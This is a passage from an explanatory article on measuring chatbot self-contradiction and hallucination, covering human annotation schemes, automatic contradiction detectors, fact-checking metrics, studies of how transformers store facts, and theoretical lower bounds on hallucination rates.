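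Early trials showed how much the task's design affects agreement between annotators, which the researchers measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa. When annotators had to watch for four to nine behaviors at once, alpha was 0.18, or 0.39 among those with graduate-level education. After the researchers split the work into tasks with one to four labels each, a graduate-level group reached 0.50. The final version also trained annotators on three practice chats and excluded those who made too many mistakes.

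For the main study, 46 students held 400 chats with four chatbots, averaging about 30 messages each. Annotators evaluated every chat with ABC-Eval and with three common alternatives: a 1-to-5 rating of each reply, a 1-to-5 rating of the whole chat, and a choice between two chats. A second annotator repeated the work on 100 chats. Agreement was higher for most of ABC-Eval's yes-or-no labels than for most of the ratings and choices.

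The narrow labels also distinguished the four chatbots better. With 32 chats per bot, the self-contradiction label showed a statistically significant difference in five of the six possible pairs. Ratings of "consistency" showed a difference in two pairs, whether annotators rated replies or whole chats, and choosing the more consistent of two chats showed a difference in one. The fact-contradiction label separated all six pairs, but the partner-contradiction label separated only one, perhaps because the four bots made that error about equally often.

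Error rates under narrow labels still depend on how researchers define each label. Blender 2, a successor to Facebook's Blender, got encyclopedic facts wrong in less than 1% of its replies, which Finch and colleagues call remarkably low. But ABC-Eval has a separate label for violations of common sense, and the four chatbots committed those in about 15–20% of replies. Under a rubric like Huawei's, which counts both as hallucination, a rate below 1% could become one above 15%.

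### What overall preferences miss

Many studies of dialogue models, including those that cast doubt on the value of size, asked people which chatbot they preferred. Preferences are quick to collect. In Finch and colleagues' study, rating a whole chat took a median of about 3 minutes, compared with 15 for the recommended set of ABC-Eval labels. But preferences are a poor guide to factual accuracy. In the same study, students' ratings of a chat's overall quality depended noticeably on whether the bot contradicted itself or violated common sense, but hardly at all on whether it got encyclopedic facts right, so a model could become much more truthful without being rated higher.

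The method used to collect human judgments can also change the results. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared five methods, using several versions of Blender. The table shows how often the 2.7-billion-parameter version won on the question of which bot sounded more human, first against a 90-million-parameter version and then against one of the same size that was not fine-tuned on conversations.

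| Method | Against the smaller model | Against the model without fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies during a live chat | 54% | 93% |
| Choose between two finished live chats | 61% | 54% |
| Choose between two self-chats | 55% | 61% |
| Score one model's replies during a live chat | 52% | 62% |
| Score one model after a live chat | 66% | 73% |

The fine-tuned model won 93% of the time under one evaluation method but only 54% under another. Smith and colleagues suggest that a reply that makes little sense is obvious to someone in the middle of the conversation but easy to miss when reading a finished transcript. The effect of model size looked smaller, and a different method showed it best. The larger model won between 49% and 66% of the time across the study's three questions.

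Some influences on the ratings had little to do with quality. The larger model lost about 70% of comparisons on its first message, possibly because it opened with "Hi" or "Hello" less often. Scores for single models also depended heavily on the day the researchers collected them. Raters preferred Blender's 2.7-billion-parameter version to its 9.4-billion-parameter version 56% of the time, but a change of method can shift a result by more than that margin, so the preference is weak evidence that dialogue models had stopped improving with size.

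### Detecting contradictions automatically

Human labeling is too slow for large experiments, so researchers have trained models to detect contradictions. Most of these models build on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "I have never left Scotland" contradicts "I loved my holiday in Sydney" but neither implies nor contradicts "I enjoy gardening".

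Nie and colleagues adapted the task to conversations with a dataset called DECODE. Crowdworkers continued existing dialogues so that the last message contradicted an earlier one by the same speaker, which produced 17,713 examples. The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model for analyzing text, to compare two messages at a time. To check the latest message uₙ, the detector pairs it with each earlier message uᵢ by the same speaker and keeps the highest score:

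contradiction score = max f(uᵢ, uₙ)

Here f is the model's estimated probability that the two messages conflict. If the scores for three earlier messages are 0.02, 0.91 and 0.10, the result is 0.91. Anything above 0.5 counts as a contradiction.

The team also tried giving RoBERTa the whole conversation at once, with a marker before each message to show who wrote it. This version scored higher than the paired version on the human-written test set (96.9% to 93.2%) but much lower on chats between people and bots (70.0% to 84.7%). When the researchers removed the earlier messages that the last one contradicted, leaving no contradiction to find, the whole-conversation version was right only 34% of the time, compared with 78% for the paired version. This suggests that, despite the speaker markers, it had learned what a contradictory message tends to sound like instead of comparing it with earlier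 messages, as pairing had forced the other version to do.

Contradictions made up half of each test set, human-written and human–bot. The human–bot test came from complete chats in which only 381 of 8,933 messages were contradictory, even though workers had deliberately provoked some of the contradictions. On these full chats, the detector found 74% of the contradictions (recall), but only 24% of the messages it flagged were contradictions (precision). Those figures imply about 283 correct flags and 900 false alarms, which means the detector wrongly flagged about 10.5% of consistent messages.

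False alarms on that scale can hide a real improvement. The share of messages that a detector flags is:

flagged = (true rate × recall) + ((1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate)

Baidu's English raters found inconsistency in 6.8% of PLATO-2's replies and 2.4% of PLATO-XL's. If those were the true rates, and the DECODE detector performed as it did in these chats, it would flag 14.8% of PLATO-2's replies and 12.0% of PLATO-XL's. PLATO-2's rate would then be less than 25% higher than PLATO-XL's, rather than nearly three times as high. If the detector's false-alarm rate were three percentage points higher for PLATO-XL, perhaps because of its style, it would flag PLATO-XL more often than PLATO-2.

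The detector is more useful for comparing bots whose contradiction rates are far apart. Across the chatbots in Nie and colleagues' study, its average score correlated at 0.81 with the rate of contradictions people found. But that relationship weakens once developers use the detector to choose a chatbot's replies. When the team had Blender generate 40 candidate replies and favor those the detector rated consistent, the share it flagged fell from 29.0% to 1.1%. Human judges saw a much smaller drop, from 31.8% to 25.6%.

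Comparing pairs of messages by the same speaker can also miss mistaken identity. If a user says she is a nurse and the bot later talks about its own night shifts on the ward, the bot may not have contradicted any of its earlier messages. Shuster and colleagues trained a separate classifier for this error.

### Harder cases in Chinese

In many conversations, a pair of messages isn't enough to identify a contradiction. In one example from CDConv, the Chinese dataset by Zheng and colleagues, a user asks which animals the bot likes, and it answers "Dogs, cats". The user then asks which animals it dislikes, and it names cats, which conflicts with the first answer only when the questions are taken into account.

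CDConv contains 11,660 short chats, each with two user messages and two replies from EVA or PLATO, and 4,351 of them end in a contradiction. Two annotators judged every chat, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. Among detectors built on RoBERTa, one given only the bot's two replies was right 75.7% of the time, and one given the whole chat was right 78.6% of the time. The best system reached 80.4%. It used three detectors in turn, one for each kind of contradiction, and gave each only the messages relevant to that kind.

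This result is consistent with DECODE. CDConv trained and tested its detectors on the same kind of chat, and under that condition the whole-conversation version also worked better in DECODE. Pairing messages worked better there only when the test chats differed from the training material, as they would if researchers applied an existing detector to a new chatbot.

The average accuracy hides large differences between kinds of error. Zheng and colleagues report these as F1, which combines precision and recall:

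F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detectors' best F1 scores were 71.0 for conflicts with the dialogue history, 49.5 for role confusion and 33.0 for conflicts within a single reply. An F1 of 49.5 means that precision, recall or both were below 50%, so these detectors would be a weak basis for testing whether speaker marking reduces role confusion.

Other mistakes involved general knowledge or arithmetic. In one chat, the detectors missed the contradiction when the bot said it worked two or three hours a day and later said it worked from 8:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m.

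### Contradictions that models write themselves

People wrote DECODE's training examples by contradicting themselves on purpose. Sato and colleagues suspected that chatbots contradict themselves differently and collected 10,503 contradictory replies from eight models, including PLATO-2, PLATO-XL and ChatGPT. They took 4,350 conversations that ended in a follow-up question and had each model reply. To find contradictions efficiently, they generated 100 candidates for each reply and kept the one that a DECODE detector considered most likely to be contradictory. Three crowdworkers then judged whether it was contradictory.

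Unlike people, models often contradict themselves within a single reply. OPT-66B, a 66-billion-parameter model from Meta, wrote that it had been to a place before and that the place was in a country it had never visited. The researchers found such conflicts in 8–24% of the contradictory replies they sampled from seven of the models, but in none of the 50 they sampled from ChatGPT and none of 200 contradictions written by people.

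The researchers then trained two detectors on equal amounts of data, one on human-written contradictions from DECODE and the other on replies from their own collection, excluding those from the model being tested. Half the examples in each test were contradictions, so random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Test replies | Detector trained on human-written contradictions | Detector trained on model-written contradictions |
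|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 95.2% | 84.2% |
| Written by the eight models | 54.0–65.5% | 69.0–80.0% |
| From Nie and colleagues' human–bot chats | 74.9% | 78.7% |

The fall from 95.2% to little better than guessing probably overstates the problem. A DECODE detector had helped pick the test replies, so the consistent ones were those it had rated most likely to be contradictory. The human–bot chats avoid this bias, and there the gap between the two detectors was only about four points. With the full DECODE training set, which is about twice as large, the detector trained on human-written examples did better than the other, scoring 82.9%. Even so, a detector that scores above 95% on human-written contradictions clearly doesn't do as well on real chatbots.

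The collection also allows a rough comparison of Baidu's two models. Workers found contradictions in 1,176 of PLATO-XL's replies (27%) and 1,074 of PLATO-2's (25%), compared with 113 of ChatGPT's (3%). PLATO-XL showed no advantage over PLATO-2 here, despite its greater size and multi-party pre-training. But each reply was the most suspicious of 100, so the counts reflect what a model can be made to say rather than how it usually replies. PLATO-XL may still produce consistent replies more often than PLATO-2 in an ordinary chat.

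### Checking facts automatically

A contradiction detector needs only the conversation, but a fact checker also needs a source of truth. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris, opened in 1899 and is 330 meters tall." The second of these three claims is wrong, because the tower opened in 1889.

The simplest automatic method counts the words that a reply shares with a trusted source text. Knowledge F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the reply's words that appear in the source, and recall, the share of the source's words that appear in the reply. A reply that repeats a 14-word source sentence but gets the year wrong matches 13 of the 14 words and scores 0.93. A correct reply, "It has towered over the French capital since 1889 and reaches 330 meters", shares only 5 words with the same source and scores 0.37. Knowledge F1 can show whether a chatbot is drawing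 on a document, but not whether its statements are true.

Mi and colleagues scored answers to Huawei's fact questions by word overlap with the correct answer and by human judgment, and the two measures ranked two of the models in opposite order. Baidu's PLATO had a higher overlap score than a 350-million-parameter version of PanGu-α, Huawei's general language model (25.4 to 17.7), but human judges marked 23.8% of PLATO's answers correct and 35.7% of PanGu-α's. PanGu-α tended to continue the text instead of simply answering, and the extra words lowered its precision even when its output contained the correct answer.

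Claim-by-claim methods avoid this by splitting the reply into single statements. FActScore (2023) checks each statement against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia and reports the share that the source supports. The Eiffel Tower reply would score two out of three. SAFE, a 2024 method from Google, uses a language model to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, search the web and decide whether the results support it. The rewriting step is especially important in dialogue, where a reply might say only "It opened ten years later".

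A score based only on the share of supported claims rewards a chatbot for saying little. "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris" would get a perfect score. The metric introduced with SAFE therefore combines that share, called precision, with a form of recall, the number of supported claims divided by a target number K, up to a maximum of 1. With K set to 3, the original reply has a precision and recall of two thirds each, so its combined score is 0.67. The shorter reply has a precision of 1 but a recall of one third, so it scores 0.5. A measure like this would have penalized PLATO-XL for stating so few facts. However, someone still has to choose K, and a good answer in casual conversation may need no facts at all.

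### Language models as judges

The third approach is to show a language model the whole reply and ask whether it contains an error. The Eiffel Tower reply does, so a study that counts faulty replies would record a 100% error rate, whereas one that counts claims would record 33%. The model may also give the wrong verdict. If it relies only on what it learned in training, it can make the same mistake about the date as the chatbot. Searching the web helps, but the search may return the wrong page or the model may misread the page. Claim-by-claim methods face the same risk whenever a language model gives the verdicts, and they can also split the reply incorrectly.

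*Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters as judges of self-contradiction. Slightly under half of the 2,728 test dialogues contained a self-contradiction. Without special training, the models were right 34% to 64% of the time. LLaMA3-8B caught 96% of the contradictions, but its overall accuracy was only 50%, so it must also have flagged more than 90% of the consistent dialogues. Reporting only the share of contradictions it caught would therefore overstate how well it judges.

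After fine-tuning, the models' accuracy rose to 95–97%, but the dataset may have made the task too easy. ChatGPT wrote all the contradictory dialogues, while the consistent ones came from two older collections, so a model could score well by recognizing ChatGPT's style instead of the contradictions. The contradictions also seem to have been clearer than those in real chats. Two people who checked 200 of them reached a kappa of 0.76, well above the 0.41 to 0.47 for Sato and colleagues' model-written replies. The models tested were small and open, so their failures are weak evidence about the much stronger models that can serve as judges today, but the two problems with the test would affect a judge of any size.

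A fairer test uses natural conversations and compares the judge's labels with those of more than one person. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) does this for nine kinds of behavior, including incorrect facts and self-contradiction, using 1,634 replies from 108 of the ABC-Eval chats. Human annotators had labeled these replies in two separate rounds, and comparing the rounds shows how closely one trained person's labels match another's. That agreement is a realistic standard for an automatic judge, because even a perfect judge could not agree with every annotator on ambiguous replies.

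## Theory and laboratory studies of facts held in parameters

Crowd ratings don't show whether PLATO-XL held more facts than smaller chatbots or stated fewer. Laboratory studies can distinguish these possibilities. Some researchers look inside trained models for the parts that recall a fact. Others train models of several sizes on facts they chose or invented, so they know exactly what each model was trained on and can measure how much it retains.

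### How a transformer can store a fact

PLATO-XL is a transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the final token's vector determines the probabilities for the next token.

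Feed-forward layers contain about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that these layers work like a memory made up of keys and values:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the token's vector, K and V are tables of parameters, and f is a function that typically turns negative numbers into zero. Each row of K is a key, and the corresponding row of V is its value. The layer compares x with each key to compute a coefficient, which is large for a good match and zero for a poor one. It then multiplies each value by its coefficient and adds up the results. For example, if one key matches text about the location of the Space Needle, its value can make "Seattle" more probable as the next word.

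Geva and colleagues studied what real keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers more often responded to topics, such as television shows. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed the text that most strongly activated its key up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing.

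However, a single key and value rarely determine a layer's prediction. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. A transformer therefore does not look up a fact by finding a single stored entry, though *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of feed-forward layers.

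### Locating and editing a single fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed a way to trace where a model recalls a fact. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal, and they saved all the internal vectors. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less probable. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its saved value. If that made "Seattle" more probable again, the restored vector must carry information that the model uses to recall the fact.

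Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring the output of a feed-forward step at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward steps in the middle layers retrieve a subject's properties while the model processes the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the sentence.

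They tested this idea by rewriting facts. Their method, ROME, treats the second table of one feed-forward layer, W, as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the method finds the key k* that the name produces and a value v* that leads the model to answer "Paris". It then changes the table so that the key returns the new value:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

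The matrix C summarizes the keys that ordinary text produces and keeps the change from disturbing them more than necessary. Λ is proportional to the difference between v* and the value the key returned before the change.

In a test of ROME on 7,500 false facts, the new answer became more probable than the old one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases with reworded prompts. For similar subjects whose old answer was still correct, that answer remained more probable in 75.4% of cases, close to the 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reduced that figure to 40.4%. After ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he had invented the first vaccine, but it did not describe another physicist, Robert Millikan, as a doctor.

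These results are good evidence that feed-forward layers affect which fact a model recalls, but they don't prove that the fact is stored where the edit is made. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) cites work by Hase and colleagues showing that the places tracing identifies are not necessarily the best places to edit. An edit could override a fact that the model stores elsewhere. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. After an edit that changes "The Space Needle is in Seattle", the model may still name the Space Needle when asked for Seattle's best-known landmark, so it seems to represent the fact separately in each direction.

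Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) raise a further objection in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained transformers without feed-forward layers and found that, with enough training, these models stored as many facts per parameter as ordinary ones, so attention layers can store facts too. With a tenth of the training, removing the feed-forward layers cut storage by a factor of more than 1.5. Removing only the last layer of a model near its storage capacity could erase much more than that layer's share of the knowledge. Facts therefore seem to depend on several layers together, which makes them hard to locate, but researchers can still measure how many a whole model can hold.

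### How many bits a parameter can hold

Allen-Zhu and Li made this measurement with invented people. A program gave each person a randomly chosen name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, along with the employer's city. It then turned these details into short English biographies. Because the details were random, a model could not work them out from general knowledge and had to store them.

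The researchers counted the stored information in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers, and a choice among 12 equally likely months takes log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. A model that gives the correct birth month a probability of 1 has stored all 3.6 bits. One that gives it a probability of 1/2 has stored 2.6, and one that gives it 1/12 has stored none. All of a person's details together take 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The number of bits stored per parameter is then:

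R = [N × (log₂ N₀ − name loss) + N × (47.6 − detail loss)] / P

N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million) and P is the number of parameters. The two losses, in bits, measure how uncertain the model still is about the names and details. For example, if a model with 100 million parameters stores 220 million bits, R is 2.2.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on facts about 10,000 to 10 million people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, whether through repeated passes over the same text or through different texts stating the same fact, capacity peaked at about 2 bits per parameter, regardless of the model's depth or width, and never exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

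Other text in the training mix can reduce storage much further. In one set of experiments, only an eighth of the training text described the people the researchers wanted the model to learn about. The rest described 100 million others, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn their details. The table converts the reported reductions into bits per parameter.

| Exposures per useful fact | Other text in training | Bits of useful facts per parameter |
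|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | 2 |
| 100 | None | 1 |
| 100 | Seven eighths random biographies | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | Seven eighths random biographies | 0.8 |
| 100 | Seven eighths random biographies, with a marker before each useful text | 0.5 |
| 100 | Seven eighths highly repetitive biographies | 1 |

The marker was a single special token, similar to "wikipedia.org" placed at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model learned only from training that text after the marker was worth remembering. PLATO-XL's speaker labels could not serve the same purpose, because they distinguish the participants in a thread rather than informative threads from uninformative ones.

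A stored fact is useful in conversation only if the model can use it to answer a new question. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this ability by fine-tuning their models on questions about half the people and then asking about the other half. The models could recall most of the facts they had stored, provided that the training text had described each person in varied wording. In their earlier work, models that saw only one fixed biography per person could complete it word for word but answered almost no questions about it.

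Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter, in *How much do language models memorize?* They trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random strings of 64 tokens. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, each token carries 11 bits and each string carries 704 bits. They defined the amount memorized as the number of bits needed to describe the strings without the model minus the number needed with it. This amount grew with the size of the dataset until it reached a plateau roughly proportional to the number of parameters.

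The two estimates are compatible, because models trained on the biographies also had to learn some English, which may have used part of their capacity, while random strings have no grammar to learn. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on web pages, models memorized individual passages until their capacity was full. When trained on more text than they could memorize, they memorized less about each passage and relied more on patterns shared across passages. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the undisclosed sizes of commercial models from the facts they can recall, treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range.

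### Why PLATO-XL probably had room to spare

At 2 bits per parameter, PLATO-XL's 11 billion parameters could hold about 22 billion bits, or 2.75 gigabytes, enough for the details of 460 million of the invented people. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The English PLATO-2, with 1.6 billion parameters, could hold 3.2 billion bits at the same rate. Baidu's explanation is possible in principle, since the larger model could hold nearly seven times as much.

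However, PLATO-XL learned from social media comments, which seldom repeat the same obscure fact. In one pass through its 811 million English examples, a fact would reach 1,000 exposures only if about one example in 811,000 stated it. Major capitals might come up that often, but the year a small museum opened almost certainly would not.

If PLATO-XL had been in the worst situation in the table, with 100 exposures per useful fact and seven eighths of its text unhelpful, it would have stored 0.05 bits of useful facts per parameter, or about 550 million bits (69 megabytes) in total. This is an illustration rather than an estimate, because forum chatter differs from random biographies. Much of the chatter is repetitive, and repetitive text did no harm in the experiment. Still, the example shows how training text could change the amount of facts a model stores by a factor of 40 without changing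 the model's size. By comparison, PLATO-XL was only seven times as large as PLATO-2.

Extra parameters may still help a model with spare capacity by letting it learn a fact from fewer exposures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites evidence that models with 7 billion parameters acquire facts more effectively in training than models with 1 billion. Similarly, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that larger models reproduced more of their training text word for word, and that models of any size were more likely to reproduce passages that appeared more often. If the same holds for forum comments, PLATO-XL could have learned more than PLATO-2 from the same text even though neither had reached its capacity.

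### Facts that appear only a few times

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how much exposure matters for real facts. For each of thousands of trivia questions, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The count is a rough measure of exposure, because only 33% of the 300 matching documents they read contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27% contained something relevant.

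BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when its training data contained around 10 matching documents and more than 55% when it contained around 10,000. People who could read the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, so the questions about rare facts were not simply harder.

To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents that matched a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents. It barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model had rarely answered those correctly.

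Larger BLOOM models did better on rare facts, but on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the number of parameters by about the same factor. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated this trend and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people who had the relevant text, though their introduction gives a figure of 10¹⁵. Both figures are far beyond the largest model they tested, which had fewer than 2 × 10¹¹ parameters, and better training text or methods could change the trend. More text of the same kind seemed unlikely to help much, because mostly the same facts were common or rare in all five of the large collections they compared.

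Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey of later research. They write that scaling has raised average performance, but that models still fail on rare, specialized, cultural and time-dependent facts.

### Models trained only on a knowledge graph

Even Kandpal and colleagues could only estimate how often each fact appeared in a model's training data. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) removed that uncertainty by training models only on a knowledge graph, a database of three-part facts such as an album, the relation "has track" and a song title. The models had 3 million to 1.6 billion parameters, and each fact appeared once per pass through the data. The researchers gave the models the first two parts of a fact and asked for the third. An answer counted as a hallucination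 if it matched none of the correct answers in the training data.

For a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training produced fewer hallucinations. For a given model size and amount of training, adding facts produced more hallucinations, because each new triple usually had to be memorized separately and did little to help the model learn the others.

Even on the smallest dataset, which had about 6.5 million facts, the largest and longest-trained model still hallucinated on about 5% of questions about facts it had seen. A shortage of parameters is an unlikely cause, because the model had nearly 250 parameters for each fact. Even at 1 bit per parameter, that is enough room per fact to store five times the details in a whole invented biography.

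Part of the error came from how the model chose its answers. The 5% rate is for answers picked at random according to their probabilities. When the model always picked the most probable token, the rate fell to about 1.5%, but the model also listed fewer of the correct answers to questions with several, such as who wrote a paper. Hron and colleagues warn that a model can easily hallucinate less by making fewer claims.

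The models needed 20 or more passes through the data to get close to the lowest error rate for their size, whereas developers at the time usually trained on each text only once or a few times. So much repetition eventually made the models worse on facts they had not seen, and none got more than half of those right. Reducing errors on seen facts to 5% required models about ten times as large as standard guidelines recommend for that amount of text. The larger the model, the harder its remaining errors were to detect, which may be a problem for developers who rely on size to reduce hallucinations.

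### A lower limit on errors

A model cannot memorize facts that its training text never states. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, calculated how often such facts should lead to false statements. Their result applies to calibrated base models, which have had pre-training but no later training to make them more truthful. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if it produces each kind of statement about as often as ordinary text does.

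The argument begins with a method from the 1950s for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many facts in the training text appear exactly once, many others have probably not appeared yet. The chance that the next statement contains a new fact is about equal to the share of training statements whose fact appears only once. A calibrated model must therefore give new statements about the same share of its output. But it cannot tell which new statements are true, and because there are far more false possibilities than true ones, most of what it produces there will be false. In symbols, with at least 99% probability:

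hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

M is the share of the n training statements whose fact appears once, and F/H is the ratio of true facts to plausible falsehoods. The facts that appear once are used only to estimate the unavoidable errors, which come from facts that do not appear at all.

The theory also covers personal anecdotes, which matters for chatbots trained on forum comments. Kalai and Vempala use the example of a post about someone who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If half of such posts describe something that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should invent about half of the posts it generates. Any chatbot's claim to have eaten a sandwich is false, but raters who look for factual errors would probably never penalize it.

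Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the theory in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to cover questions and the answer "I don't know". For arbitrary facts with no pattern to learn, such as birthdays, they proved with the same 99% confidence that:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. If 100 million training examples each state someone's birthday, and 20 million of them concern a person who appears only once, then s is 0.20. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so 2/E is 0.0055, and the next term is 0.0146. A perfectly calibrated model will therefore give a wrong date at least 18.0% of the time. The same theorem describes a calibrated method that errs at most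 20.1% of the time, so the lower bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated method can achieve. With only 1 million examples and the same share of one-time birthdays, the lower bound falls to 7.7%, because a smaller sample allows less certainty.

The 20% in this example is a share of training examples, not of people. If the other 80 million examples mention 8 million people ten times each, those who appear only once make up 71% of everyone named. The error rate also holds only if users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. If they ask mostly about obscure people, the rate will be higher.

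The formula does not include the number of parameters, so increasing a model from 1.6 billion to 11 billion parameters would not lower this limit if the training text stayed the same. But the limit does not cover every kind of error. Kalai and colleagues also show that a model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. A model that is too simple will misclassify more of them. For example, a model that uses only the previous two words cannot tell whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. A more capable model can avoid such errors, and a larger one can also retain more of the facts in its training text.

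### What the limit assumes

The proofs assume that the training text contains no errors, which makes them conservative, since a model that copies false statements will do worse. They also assume that nobody could infer the missing facts from a rule, so they do not cover arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. The 2023 proof also requires that no missing fact be much more probable than the average missing fact.

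*Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, points out that the 2023 framework has no standard of truth apart from the training source. A statement counts as a fact if the source could have produced it, and as a hallucination if not. By that definition, a model trained on Reddit would not be hallucinating if it repeated a popular Reddit myth, although a rater who checked the claim would mark it wrong.

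Calibration is the assumption that developers can most easily give up. Pre-training tends to produce calibration because, if a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements it rated likely, adjusting those probabilities would reduce its training penalty. Later training has other goals. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its answers.

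A developer can therefore get below the limit by training a model to abstain. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and neither would a program that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and abstained on everything else. Both would be badly calibrated, because people don't write that way. Kalai and colleagues also cite other theoretical work finding that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A chatbot that keeps to safe small talk avoids errors by giving up part of that range.

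Retrieval avoids the limit by supplying the missing fact when the user asks for it. Kandpal and colleagues gave models the Wikipedia passage that contained the answer, and accuracy rose most on rare facts. A simple search engine that supplied three passages also helped, though it was slightly worse at finding passages about rare subjects. Retrieval can also help with facts that appeared in the training data but that the model did not retain.

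### Why models guess instead of abstaining

Developers should be able to prevent these errors by training models to abstain, but a large model may still guess when told not to. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, which has about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers blame the scoring of most tests, which gives one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

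They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If p is the chance that an answer is right, its average score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would lose 1 point on average by answering, so it should abstain. One that is 95% sure would gain 0.5 points.

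A model that searches and finds nothing useful still scores better on most tests by guessing. Baidu's 2021 hallucination score, by contrast, rewarded a chatbot for avoiding facts.

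## Fact-question tests on smaller and larger models

A set of factual questions gives every model the same number of chances to be right or wrong, unlike casual conversation. Bao and colleagues relied on this kind of test when they argued that more parameters reduce hallucination. They cited *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which tested models of four sizes without letting them look anything up.

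### Accuracy by size

The models belonged to Google's T5 family. In pre-training, T5 learned to fill in words removed from web text. Given "President Franklin ___ born ___ January 1882", for example, it had to supply "D. Roosevelt was" and "in". Roberts and colleagues then fine-tuned each size of model to answer questions, giving it only the question as input. Natural Questions and WebQuestions contain questions that people typed into search engines, while TriviaQA's questions come from quiz-league websites. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched an accepted answer.

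| Parameters | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 25.9 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| 770 million | 28.5 | 30.6 | 35.9 |
| 3 billion | 30.4 | 33.6 | 43.4 |
| 11 billion | 32.6 | 37.2 | 50.1 |
| 11 billion, with extra training on names and dates | 34.8 | 40.8 | 60.5 |

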